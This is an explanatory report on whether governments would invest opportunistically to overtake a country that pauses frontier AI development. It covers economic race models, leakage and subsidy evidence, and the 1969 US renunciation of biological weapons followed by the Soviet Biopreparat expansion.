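# Government investment to overtake countries that pause AI development

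## What it means to invest while a rival pauses

A country that stops or limits its own work on a technology usually cannot stop others from continuing, and some governments may see a chance to take the lead. They can put public money into their own industry, cut its taxes, relax its rules, and hire the scientists whose projects have ended. Opportunistic investment is public support of this kind that a government adds, beyond what it already planned, because a rival has stopped. A unilateral pause, in which one country stops and its rivals make no matching commitment, invites such investment.

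The idea now comes up mostly in arguments about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In September 2026 Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, ruled out a moratorium on AI development because "China will overlap us" (*Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). President Trump gave a similar reason that day, saying that America was ahead and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under Chinese control. Homeland Security Newswire's *The AI Race Isn’t Real* quotes Vance's remark and rejects the idea of an AI race.

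People often also worry that the country that pulls ahead will be the less careful one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that building very capable AI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so whoever is willing to drop safety may get there first.

### Four claims in one

Put together, the worry is that if one country pauses AI, another will spend its way past and take less care. That is four claims:

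1. The rival speeds up after the pause.
2. It speeds up because of the pause.
3. It overtakes the country that paused.
4. It takes less care than the paused country would have taken.

A government may invest because a rival has paused, and its country may overtake that rival, but evidence for one is often not evidence for the other. Suppose the leader is twelve months ahead and stops completely, while the follower continues at its old pace using its own ideas. The follower draws level after a year without any extra public money, and moves ahead if the pause continues. A government may also invest heavily in response to its rival's pause and still fall short because the pause ends too soon or the money achieves little.

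A pause may or may not change how careful the rival is. A careless rival may have been careless all along, in which case the pause changes who leads but not how the rival behaves. The rival may instead cut corners to exploit the opening, or it may relax because nobody is ahead of it. The country that worries about a careless rival may also be in a hurry itself. The US Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risks of AI systems whose aims do not quite match those of the people using them.

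### What the restriction leaves the rival to work with

Politicians use "pause" loosely, and the looseness matters, because different restrictions leave a rival with different means.

When a country fully pauses its own AI development, its rival keeps its chips, suppliers, customers and researchers, and can try to hire the people the pause has left idle. But the rival loses a leader to follow. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, calls such following "drafting", after the cyclist who saves effort by riding behind another. A drafting laboratory trains on the leader's model outputs, reuses methods the leader has proven, and buys older training data at a discount. When the leader stops, so does the supply of new things to copy. The twelve-month calculation above assumed a follower with its own ideas; a follower that relies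 on the leader's ideas will take longer, and may slow down.

A partial restriction limits one activity, one source of funding or one use, and allows the rest. One example is "pacing", a term from the 2026 American debate. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, defines it as running frontier research below its maximum speed, for example by capping the compute (computing power) that laboratories use for research while they continue to deploy AI. What a rival gains depends on the details of the restriction. As ChinaTalk points out, a cap on compute slows the leader's actual progress, whereas a rule that delays the release of finished models does not, and it gives followers less to learn from.

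Most concrete demands from AI safety advocates are also partial. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that they would affect the race by 1 or 2 percent. It adds that most people who want a complete stop want a mutual one, and that the campaign group Pause AI, for example, asks for a treaty that China would sign. A full unilateral pause is therefore the hard case, but few people propose it.

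Export denial restricts what others may buy. The AI company Anthropic argued for it in 2026, saying that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute and largely need to avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Under export denial, the rival loses inputs, but the leader keeps developing AI and the rival still has plenty to copy. The rival's government also has a strong reason to fund domestic substitutes, because it can no longer buy what it needs from the leader. If Beijing spends heavily on chips after Washington stops selling them, it does not follow that Beijing would spend heavily on AI after Washington stopped building it.

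In the formal model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a follower catches up sooner if the leader slows itself, and later if the leader reduces the follower's research or the flow of ideas reaching it.

### What a government can do, and how fast

Industrial policy is government support for particular firms, sectors or regions. *Industrial Policy Since the Great Financial Crisis*, a 2025 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper by Evenett, Jakubik and colleagues, reports that subsidies are its main instrument in both rich and poor countries. A government that wants to exploit a rival's pause has roughly seven tools.

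| Tool | How it works | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Pay a laboratory or firm for particular work | Medium run; applications, review and hiring come first |
| State investment funds | Buy shares in companies that private investors find too risky or too slow | Months to commit the money, years to build a factory with it |
| Tax relief | Lowers the cost of research for any firm that does it | Short run; firms adjust budgets they already control |
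| Cheap power or land | Lowers the cost of a plant or data centre | Quick where there is spare capacity, years where the grid must grow |
| Public computing | Gives researchers and companies time on state-owned machines | Quick on existing machines, years for new ones |
| Recruitment of foreign scientists | Offers visas, salaries and laboratories | Short to medium run |
| Lighter rules | Remove permits, tests or reporting duties | Days by executive order, longer by statute |

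The speeds for grants, tax relief and recruitment follow a table in a presentation by the economist Van Reenen (2022). The other speeds are based on how long the steps plausibly take, and nobody has measured them as carefully.

The evidence behind Van Reenen's table comes from *A Toolkit of Policies to Promote Innovation* (Bloom, Van Reenen and Williams, 2019), a review of research on innovation policy. The evidence is strongest for tax relief. When tax relief makes research 10 percent cheaper, firms do at least 10 percent more of it in the long run. But some of the apparent increase can be fake. After one change in Chinese tax rules, companies relabelled a good deal of ordinary spending as research. Public funding can also increase private spending. A 10 percent rise in publicly funded military research at private firms caused a 3 percent rise in firms' own spending.

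The supply of researchers limits what all of these tools can achieve. Bloom and colleagues describe a case they acknowledge is extreme, in which a fixed number of scientists do all of a country's research. If the government there doubles its research budget, wages rise without any increase in research. Recruitment therefore deserves special attention after a rival pauses. A government ordinarily has to lure foreign scientists away from work they like, but a pause may end that work. American chemistry gained this way in the 1930s, when Jewish scientists expelled by the Nazi regime arrived.

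Governments can announce industrial policy quickly, but results take longer. Jakubik, Jaumotte and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Policy Is Adapting to Crises, but Remains Hard to Implement Effectively*, count at least 305 industrial policy measures that governments attributed to the war in the Middle East in its first two months. In slides from the IMF (2026), one additional measure is associated with a 5.6 percent rise in a product's export competitiveness four years later. The rise was 9 percent for products in which the country was already competitive; for the others, competitiveness fell in the short term. Exports are an imperfect guide to AI, but if the pattern carries over, public money would help a strong second-place country far more than a distant one, and a pause of a year or two could end before much of the spending had an effect.

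### Leakage

When one country stops an activity, some of it may reappear elsewhere. Leakage is the share that does.

In a hypothetical case, Country A does 100 units of research a year and Country B does 60. A halts 50 units of its work, and the following year B does 75. B's existing plans would have taken it to 65 anyway, so only 10 of its 15 added units are extra. Leakage, the share of the halted work that moves to B, is therefore 10 out of 50 units, or 20 percent. Counting all of B's growth would overstate it as 30 percent.

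Total research in the two countries is now 125 units a year, compared with 165 had there been no pause. B does 75 of those units and A does 50, and B would have done more than A even without leakage. People who fear the technology itself will focus on the lower total, while people who fear coming second will focus on B's lead.

Leakage also includes more than opportunistic investment. Of B's 10 extra units, perhaps seven belong to companies from A that moved their laboratories without any inducement. The other three exist because B's government paid for them, and only these are evidence that it exploited the pause.

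The closest measurements come from research on tax competition. Bloom and colleagues report that inventors and laboratories do move towards lower taxes, but that relocation does not explain all of the growth in research that follows a tax credit, and research rises at the national level too. They also describe the effect of "patent boxes", low tax rates on income from patents that several European countries introduced. Companies transferred ownership of some patents to those countries, but the amount of invention there did not change. A company under a pause could likewise move little more than its registered office.

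### Would it have happened anyway?

In every real case, planned growth like B's five units is hard to estimate because nobody can observe it. A simple before-and-after comparison ignores this counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the pause.

The mistake is easy to make because governments already subsidise so much. The OECD's *Industrial subsidies hit USD 108 billion and reshape global competition* (2026) finds that support is heaviest, relative to revenue, in a few sectors, including semiconductors. *Industrial Policy as Market-Shaping Competition* (Martín Espejo, 2026) counts about 1,100 selective measures a year across China, the European Union and the United States in the 2010s, and close to 1,900 a year by 2022–2024. At that rate, a new subsidy will follow almost any event in a strategic industry within a year.

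Timing alone can therefore mislead about why a government subsidises a product. Martín Espejo finds that since 2020, often 60 to 80 percent of the subsidies from one of the three powers came within twelve months of a rival's subsidy for the same product. Some of this is surely retaliation, but the share would also be high if all three governments favoured chips and batteries for their own reasons, and it was already between a third and two thirds in 2009–2016.

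These subsidies also follow a rival's push rather than a pause. Evenett and colleagues find that until about 2020 governments added fewer measures for products that big exporters already supported heavily, and that afterwards they added more for such products. If governments now match what their rivals do, a rival that stops might give them less reason to spend. This evidence is too weak to rely on, because the results are correlations and the post-2020 link is statistically indistinguishable from zero when the paper splits its data at 2020 and by national income. The database also leaves out regulatory standards, so it cannot be used to measure how often governments compete by relaxing them.

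A better test needs a comparison that the pause did not affect. If a rival's spending on the paused technology rises from 100 to 150, while its spending on a related technology that nobody paused rises from 100 to 140 over the same years, the pause accounts for at most about 10 of the extra 50. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. SUERF's *Industrial policies and firm performance* describes similar work comparing firms in subsidised sectors with firms in other sectors across 38 countries.

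Comparing similar groups gives more convincing estimates of what funding achieves, and these estimates are often smaller. One study in the review by Bloom and colleagues compared American scientists who narrowly won a large medical research grant with others who narrowly missed one. The winners published only about 7 percent more over five years, probably because many of the losers found money elsewhere. Counting only the winners' papers would have greatly overstated the grant's effect.

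Researchers cannot compare countries that narrowly chose to pause with those that narrowly chose not to. To judge whether a pause prompted an investment, they must rely on the investing country's record before the pause, its published plans, its conduct in neighbouring fields, and documents in which officials give their reasons. The earlier record matters especially for China, which built its subsidy system over more than a decade (Martín Espejo, 2026), while the European Union and the United States moved sharply towards subsidies only after 2017. A Chinese programme that follows American restraint may well have already been in preparation.

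### Which episodes can test the claim

A past episode is a useful test if a government or its scientists held back, a rival was free to continue, and enough is now known to check what the rival did. The American renunciation of biological weapons in 1969, the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA (the splicing of genes from different organisms), the American limits on stem-cell funding from 2001, and Singapore's moratorium on new data centres all meet these conditions. Europe's AI Act is a partial restriction, and its results are still coming in. American chip controls, which deny exports to rivals, serve as a contrast.

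In some of these episodes the rival did not take advantage of the pause, and leaving them out would make it look as if rivals always surge. Bloom and colleagues mention the same problem in the economics of research. In 1958 Zvi Griliches estimated an enormous return on research into hybrid corn, but conceded that this was like calculating the profits of oil drilling from one successful well. An estimate of the overall return must also count the "dry holes", the research that failed. Pauses that no rival exploited are easy to miss, because a government that notices a rival's restraint and does nothing about it leaves few documents and attracts few historians.

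The historical cases are also biased in the other direction, and careful selection cannot remove this bias. Governments are more likely to give up a technology when they think it is of little use to them or when their lead looks safe. Rivals may then ignore the opening because they have little to gain from it. The US and Chinese governments both badly want frontier AI, so a rival's indifference in an older case is weaker evidence than it first appears that a rival would ignore a pause in AI.

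## What models of a technology race predict when one side stops

In economists' models, when one competitor cuts back, the other may increase its own effort or reduce it, depending on whether the cutback makes extra effort more or less rewarding.

### A market left open

*Export Subsidies and International Market Share Rivalry* (Brander and Spencer 1984; journal version 1985) gives the classic model of governments backing their own firms against foreign ones. Two firms in different countries sell an identical product to a third country. Each chooses how much to produce, taking the other's output as given.

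Suppose each unit sells for 12 − x − y dollars more than it costs to make, where x is the firm's own output and y is its rival's. The firm's profit is x(12 − x − y). A little more output adds 12 − 2x − y per unit to profit, so the firm expands until that sum reaches zero, which gives

x = 6 − y/2.

For every unit the rival cuts, the firm's best output rises by half a unit. This ratio holds whenever the demand curve is a straight line and unit costs are constant. If neither government intervenes, each firm makes 4 units. If one firm stops, the other expands to 6. It replaces 2 of the 4 lost units, so leakage is 50 percent and total output falls from 8 units to 6.

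All of this happens without public money. A government can raise its country's earnings by promising its firm a subsidy before the firms choose their output. The foreign firm then expects the subsidised firm to expand, so it produces less. With these numbers the best subsidy is $3 a unit. The subsidised firm makes 6 units and its rival makes 3, and the country earns $18 after paying for the subsidy, compared with $16 without it. But the other government has the same incentive, and when both subsidise, each pays $2.40 a unit and each country earns only $11.52.

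If one government gives up its subsidy, the other's best subsidy rises from $2.40 to $3, which is opportunistic investment on a small scale. The country that gave up its subsidy earns $9, less than it earned when both governments subsidized. Brander and Spencer conclude that a government cannot expect to deter its rival by abstaining.

If one country stops its firm altogether, rather than just its subsidy, the other country's government has no reason in the model to subsidize its own firm, which expands anyway. The subsidy benefited the country only because it made the foreign firm retreat, and a firm that has stopped cannot retreat any further. In the model, a country whose firm has the export market to itself loses money on any subsidy. A government that expects the pause to end may still want to fund factories or laboratories that would make it harder for the paused firm to return, but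 this simple model has no later period in which that could matter.

Spencer and Brander, in *International R & D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy*, apply the same reasoning to research subsidies and again find that each country has a reason to subsidise, although all would be better off if none did. If firms compete by setting prices rather than quantities, however, the best policy can be a tax.

### A prize almost won

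In a race for a single prize, extra speed is worth only what it adds to the chance of winning. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI laboratories that compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe that would ruin them all. A laboratory that is already likely to win gains little by hurrying and has more to lose from a catastrophe.

Gan's payoff formula can also describe two unequal countries. This example assumes that the prize is worth three times what a country keeps if it loses safely, and that each month of head start multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.08, as in Gan's calibration. For a country with a one-in-four chance of winning, arriving a month sooner raises the value of its position by 2.4 percent. The gain peaks at 2.5 percent when the chance is one in three, then falls to 1.3 percent at three in four and about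 half a percent at nine in ten. A follower whose rival has paused would race slightly harder at first and ease off as it pulled ahead.

Gan finds that when laboratories start from the same position, a small slowdown by one makes the others slow too if the prize is large enough. The prize must exceed N(N − 2) times what a losing laboratory keeps, where N is the number of laboratories. That threshold is three times the loser's share for three laboratories and zero for two, so a single rival always slows a little. But rivals slow by less than the first laboratory does, and one laboratory's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them.

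AI development is both a market and a race. If American companies paused, competitors could take their customers, so a government that cared mainly about exports would want its firms to expand. A government that had been racing mainly because it feared an American victory would have less reason to race.

A third possibility is that one side's pause does not change what the other side does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's. A pause by the rival makes the country more secure, but it does not change how much security the country gains from another unit of capability. The paper treats the arms race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing whatever the other does. That follows almost directly from the formula, which has no term for a disaster that both countries would suffer.

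### Safety as a gap divided by enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how much care teams take in an AI race. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety effort between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety effort, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's project succeeds with a probability equal to its safety effort, and otherwise causes a disaster.

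A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader chooses safety effort s. The follower can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − e)s to it. Or it can try to win, but to beat the leader's score it must cut its own safety effort to just below s minus the capability gap. Winning is then worth about s − gap. The follower stays out as long as

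(1 − e)s ≥ s − gap, which simplifies to s ≤ gap / e.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race. It therefore chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by the enmity, or full safety if the gap is larger than the enmity.

| Capability gap | Enmity | Leader's safety effort | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
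| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 100% |

Halving the gap halves the leader's safety effort, and halving the enmity as well restores it. The formula gives the same result whichever country leads. If Country A is ahead by 0.4 and pauses until Country B is ahead by 0.4, the leader's safety effort is 0.5 at both points but falls to zero when the two countries are level. The model implies that being overtaken is most dangerous when the countries are level or nearly so, and that a rival with a large enough lead can take as much care as the old leader could. However, the model describes a single contest with fixed capabilities, so this example compares three separate races and does not follow one race through time.

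In the first row of the table, the follower would set its safety effort at 0.1, a fifth of the leader's. The two have the same values, and the follower chooses less safety only because it is behind. A rival's carelessness while it is behind is therefore weak evidence that it would be careless in the lead.

### Luck, secrecy and frustrated followers

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck through a parameter called decisiveness, which sets how strongly a performance advantage raises the odds of winning. When decisiveness is infinite, the paper's results match those of Armstrong and colleagues. When it is finite, a tie is less dangerous. The paper's equations imply that two evenly matched countries each choose a safety effort of 2 / (decisiveness × enmity),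 up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.8, that is 0.25 at a decisiveness of 10 and 0.5 at 5. A leader that lets its rival catch up early, when nobody knows which research will succeed, takes a smaller risk than one that does so near the end of the race.

If inspectors can verify a pause, the rival also learns how far ahead the leader is. Armstrong and colleagues found that such knowledge can be harmful. In one case with two teams at maximum enmity, their formulas give a 25 percent chance of disaster when neither team knows either team's capability, including its own, and 52 percent when both teams know both capabilities. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when decisiveness is high, full knowledge is worse than each country knowing only its own capability. At lower decisiveness it is better, because a country that knows it is far behind stops taking risks. They illustrate the danger of secrecy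 with the missile race of the 1950s. Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States rushed to build missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

Which country leads starts to matter once countries differ in how much they mind a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind more than autocracies, by analogy with war, where democracies tend to take more trouble to avoid casualties. In their model, a democracy then takes less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

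*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that takes place over time. Countries gain knowledge at random, and in each period they either wait or deploy what they have. Deploying technology at the limit of a country's knowledge is risky, and deploying something a step less advanced is safer. A country that reaches the top level of knowledge can deploy without risk. A country that is behind may win by luck with inferior technology.

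In the newer model, whether a gap or a tie is more dangerous depends on enmity multiplied by the chance that the less advanced technology works. When this product is moderate, the follower waits until it has caught up before gambling, so closing the gap raises the risk. When the product is high, the follower gambles while it is still behind, and catching up makes it more careful because it can get the same performance more safely. A pause by the leader could therefore reduce the danger when the rivalry is bitter and the follower is capable, whereas it would increase the danger in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The models disagree because the follower never wins by luck in the older one, and because it benefits from waiting to learn more only in the newer one.

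Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples with low enmity, a follower will deploy its best technology only if the chance of disaster is below about 17 percent. A leader that paused to work on safety and published partial results could lower that chance enough for its rival to deploy. Larger safety improvements reduce the risk overall.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, ask when a race needs rules. In their model, developers choose each round whether to follow safety precautions, and they copy what has worked for others. Han and colleagues work out separately when safe conduct is best for everyone and when imitation leads developers to it. Rules help when imitation doesn't lead developers to the conduct that is best for everyone. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*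 (2022), a later summary of this research, reports that punishing unsafe conduct unconditionally makes society worse off in some short races, because it holds back useful innovation.

### A follower that keeps racing

Two models from 2026 deal directly with a leader that pauses while its follower continues. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, a safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm's capability can rise at full speed. Danger arises only when the more capable firm is above the threshold.

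The outcome depends on how hazardous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit rises with its own capability, β the rate at which that profit falls as its rival's capability grows, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), lasting restraint by both firms is not stable under strategies that respond only to the current state of the race. If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is not stable, because a leader gains by slowing briefly even if its rival never slows. Between these thresholds, both racing and mutual restraint are stable, and which one occurs depends on the firms' expectations.

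In an example from this middle range, α is 2, β is 1 and g is one half, so the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the hazard is 0.9. A leader with a small lead slows to the pace of safety progress, and the follower races until it catches up. If the follower then slows as well, both stay safe for good. If it never slows, the leader has given up its lead for only a short period of safety and ends up about 1.5 percent worse off than if it had raced throughout. The follower behaves the same way in both cases until it catches up, so a leader that pauses cannot tell from a rival's speed alone whether the rival means to overtake it or to stop once they are level.

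Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers. When both states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. When they are nearly level and fear it less, both race. In a case they call Subversion, the leader fears catastrophe and is confident enough of winning to pause, while the follower fears it less and sees a chance to get ahead. So a leader can rationally pause even though it expects its rival to continue. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Their model shows that a moratorium can be in a state's interest, but whether it is depends on how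 much governments fear losing control of AI.

### How long overtaking takes

None of this shows how soon a follower would get ahead, but simple arithmetic gives a rough estimate. Here, the lead is measured in months of progress and speed in months of progress per calendar month, with the leader's normal speed set to 1.

- If the leader stops, time to overtake = lead ÷ follower's speed.
- If the leader slows, time to overtake = lead ÷ (follower's speed − leader's speed).

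If the slowed leader is still at least as fast as the follower, the follower never catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses the term "catch-up time" for the number of months a leader could halt and still be ahead.

In an invented example, the leader is 10 months ahead and the follower normally moves at speed 1. A subsidy makes the follower 25 percent faster. Half of the follower's speed comes from drafting behind the leader. The follower loses that half if the leader stops, and loses a quarter of its speed if the leader drops to half speed.

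| Follower's situation | Leader stops | Leader at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 months | 20 months |
| Subsidy | 8 months | 13 months |
| Loss of drafting | 20 months | 40 months |
| Subsidy and loss of drafting | 16 months | 23 months |

The subsidy shortens the time the follower needs to overtake by a fifth when the leader stops, but by at least a third when the leader only slows. The effect is larger when the leader slows because the two speeds are closer, so a small increase in the follower's speed changes the difference between them by a larger proportion. Opportunistic investment is therefore a more serious objection to pacing than to a complete halt, although the follower takes longer to overtake under pacing in every row of the table.

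The drafting rows probably overstate the delay. A follower that is 10 months behind still has 10 months of the leader's finished work to copy, so it might not slow down until it had nearly caught up. The loss of drafting would then do little to protect the lead and would mainly limit how far ahead the follower could get.

### Spending a lead early or late

A country with a lead can use it to slow down without falling behind, but it can use each month of lead only once. Opponents of an early unilateral pause say it uses those months when they are least valuable, because today's systems are less dangerous than later ones will be. A leader that pauses now may reach the dangerous stage level with its rival, with no time left for extra safety work. In the terms used by Armstrong and colleagues, the pause would have reduced the gap between them just when the size of that gap determines how much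 care the leader can take.

Gan's calibration shows why late months might be worth more. The critical period runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed it lasts 18 months, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months.

But in the same calibration, an early pause sets a laboratory back by much less than the length of the pause. Gan assumes that a laboratory's stock of chips keeps growing while its research is halted, so that it restarts faster. A six-month halt at the beginning then delays the finish by only about 2.4 months, while a six-month halt in month 15 delays it by about 5.2. The early halt adds less time before the finish, but it also gives up less of the lead. This advantage would disappear if companies stopped buying chips during a pause, as their investors might well demand. A late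 halt also carries a separate risk, because the laboratory already has a more dangerous model in use during the halt.

The main reply to the opponents is that a lead adds no safety unless the country uses it to slow down, and a country that intends to do so later may not. Its companies are racing one another as well as the foreign rival. In Gan's model, three laboratories race through the critical period in 18 months even without a foreign competitor, because no single laboratory controls the national lead or can decide to use it to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, even a leader that would have paused earlier also prefers to race once capability is far above the safety threshold, because safety would take too long to catch up.

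Suppose that using a month of lead to slow down later adds three times as much safety as using it now. Waiting is then better only if the chance that the country will slow down later is greater than one in three. People who favour an early pause tend to put that chance low, while opponents tend to put it higher or to think that a late month is worth far more than three early ones. An early pause might also persuade the rival to pause, which would change the calculation, but a leader that counts on this takes the gamble described in Fudenberg and Koh's example.

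### What the models leave out

In Brander and Spencer's model, governments spend money on a product that endangers nobody, while the race models include danger but hardly any public spending. Emery-Xu and colleagues, for instance, fix each country's resources in advance, reasoning that such races are too short for governments to expand their budgets greatly. None of these models can therefore show directly whether a subsidy prompted by a pause makes the rival less careful. Armstrong and colleagues' formula suggests that the answer depends on timing. A subsidy narrows the gap while the subsidised country is behind, leaving the leader less room for care. Once the subsidised country leads, the subsidy widens the gap and gives that country more room for care.

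Most of the models treat enmity between countries as fixed, but a pause might change it. A rival could take the pause as evidence that the leader does not want to dominate it, or as a sign of weakness. These models also treat each country as a single decision-maker, although a finance ministry, an army and a group of private companies may want different things from a rival's pause.

The numbers in these models have even less support. Gan takes the 75 percent chance of catastrophe if development continues at full speed from a scenario, and calls the whole calibration illustrative. Nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness for any pair of countries, and it is when those values are high that the models disagree about the effect of closing a gap.

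## The US gives up biological weapons in 1969 and the Soviet Union expands its programme

In November 1969 the United States stopped making biological weapons without asking for anything in return. About two years later the Soviet Union approved a huge expansion of its own programme, which it kept secret until defectors exposed it. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory and killed at least 66 people. This is one of the closest historical parallels to what critics of a unilateral pause fear. Historians know the order of events fairly well, but much less about why the Soviet leaders acted as they did.

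### What Nixon gave up

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon renounced all biological weapons, whether meant to kill or to incapacitate, and limited American work to defensive research. In February 1970 he also renounced toxin weapons, which use poisons that living things produce. The military then destroyed its stocks, which included more than 200 pounds of anthrax, and converted its facilities.

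*The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs* (Wampler, 2001) collects the declassified papers behind the decision. Melvin Laird, the Secretary of Defense, asked for a review in April 1969 because he expected growing criticism of the programmes, which the Vietnam War had made unpopular. A panel of presidential science advisers recommended giving up the weapons altogether. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, a former colleague of the national security adviser Henry Kissinger, supplied studies arguing that the weapons were risky and of little military use. Laird was content to keep research for defence and to guard against technological surprise, and the country kept its nuclear weapons. Nixon also saw a political benefit, and the day after the announcement he had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have managed it.

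Not everyone agrees that the US gave up little. *Biological warfare*, a book review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, points out that Nixon ended the programme just when 25 years of effort had paid off. Both views may be right, since a working weapon can still add little to a nuclear arsenal.

The US pause was also incomplete. Nixon's order allowed research on offensive uses where defence required it, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) secretly kept a small stock of biological agents in breach of the ban. A Senate investigation exposed the stock in 1975.

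Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, separating them from chemical weapons for the first time. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971, then worked out the final wording with the United States. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the two governments dropped on-site inspections and a ban on research, both important parts of the British draft. Nixon had said in his 1969 statement that he would seek "necessary safeguards".

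Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975. It prohibits developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons. Formally, it made the American pause mutual, but neither side had any right to check the other's compliance.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet programme began in 1928, when no other country had one. By the late 1960s it was small and stagnant. Zilinskas (2016) gives two likely reasons in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. Most senior officers had come to think that nuclear weapons made the programme unnecessary. Soviet biology had also fallen far behind, because until 1964 Stalin and then Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics.

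Yuri Ovchinnikov and General Yefim Smirnov did most to revive the programme. Ovchinnikov was a gifted and politically ambitious chemist who advised the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body. Smirnov had run the military's biological weapons work since 1954. In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly wrote to the party's Central Committee, urging it to apply the new biotechnology to weapons. He is said to have modelled the letter on a physicist's letter to Stalin about nuclear weapons. In a perhaps apocryphal remark, he said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Several scientists later said that he had no personal interest in weapons and wanted money and influence for his field.

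A secret 1971 edict made military biotechnology a high priority and created Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that reported to the General Staff, the military's central command. According to Leitenberg, the Central Committee approved the expansion at the very end of that year, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the treaty.

Biopreparat was a convincing cover because the Soviet Union already had a large civilian industry that used microbes to make medicines and food supplements. A second edict, in 1974, promoted the same new science in medicine, farming and industry, so weapons work could continue alongside genuine civilian research. Institutes of the Academy of Sciences also took part. Managers at Biopreparat often did not know what the military planned to do with their results.

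Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 Soviet research, development and production facilities, divided among Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health. At least seven or eight were reserve factories that could start large-scale production within a year of an order. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* gives a slightly higher total of five military sites and nearly 50 others. The programme employed tens of thousands of people at its peak, according to Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), an article on Leitenberg and Zilinskas's history of the programme.

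### Did the American pause cause the expansion?

The Soviet Union certainly sped up its programme after the United States stopped, but the evidence on its motives is poor. The Russian government still keeps the records of the decision secret, and most of what historians know comes from Biopreparat scientists who lacked the clearance to see how their superiors reached it. Even the account of Ovchinnikov's letter comes from a defector who had never read the letter.

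Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision:

- the existing programme, which gave supporters a base
- the civilian industry, which could hide a bigger one
- lobbying by scientists
- the military's appetite for any new Western technology
- the General Staff's view of the balance of power with the United States and China
- the good chance of keeping the work secret

None of these motives was to exploit an opening left by the American withdrawal, though the hope of surprise is the closest. Zilinskas thinks the Soviet military wanted weapons that its enemies did not know about and could not defend against, and an enemy that has given up biological weapons may well watch the field less closely.

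Many Soviet officials seem not to have believed that the United States had given up biological weapons. The KGB, the Soviet security service, told scientists in the secret laboratories that the Americans were still developing them and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories, which the US government was converting to cancer research, and complained that the visit was superficial. One theory was that the Americans had moved the work to universities and companies.

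Soviet leaders who sincerely believed that the United States had a hidden programme thought they were still in a race, so they were not knowingly exploiting a pause. But Zilinskas reasons that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American programme had ended, even if they did not pass this on. He suspects that Smirnov used the story of a hidden programme to win over doubtful generals.

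American disinformation helped make the story plausible. From 1965 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American chemical and biological research. After Nixon's announcement they continued without telling other agencies, using a double agent to report that the United States still had a covert weapons programme. The National Security Council and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the operation had ended by the middle of the year. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asks whether the Americans had been too clever.

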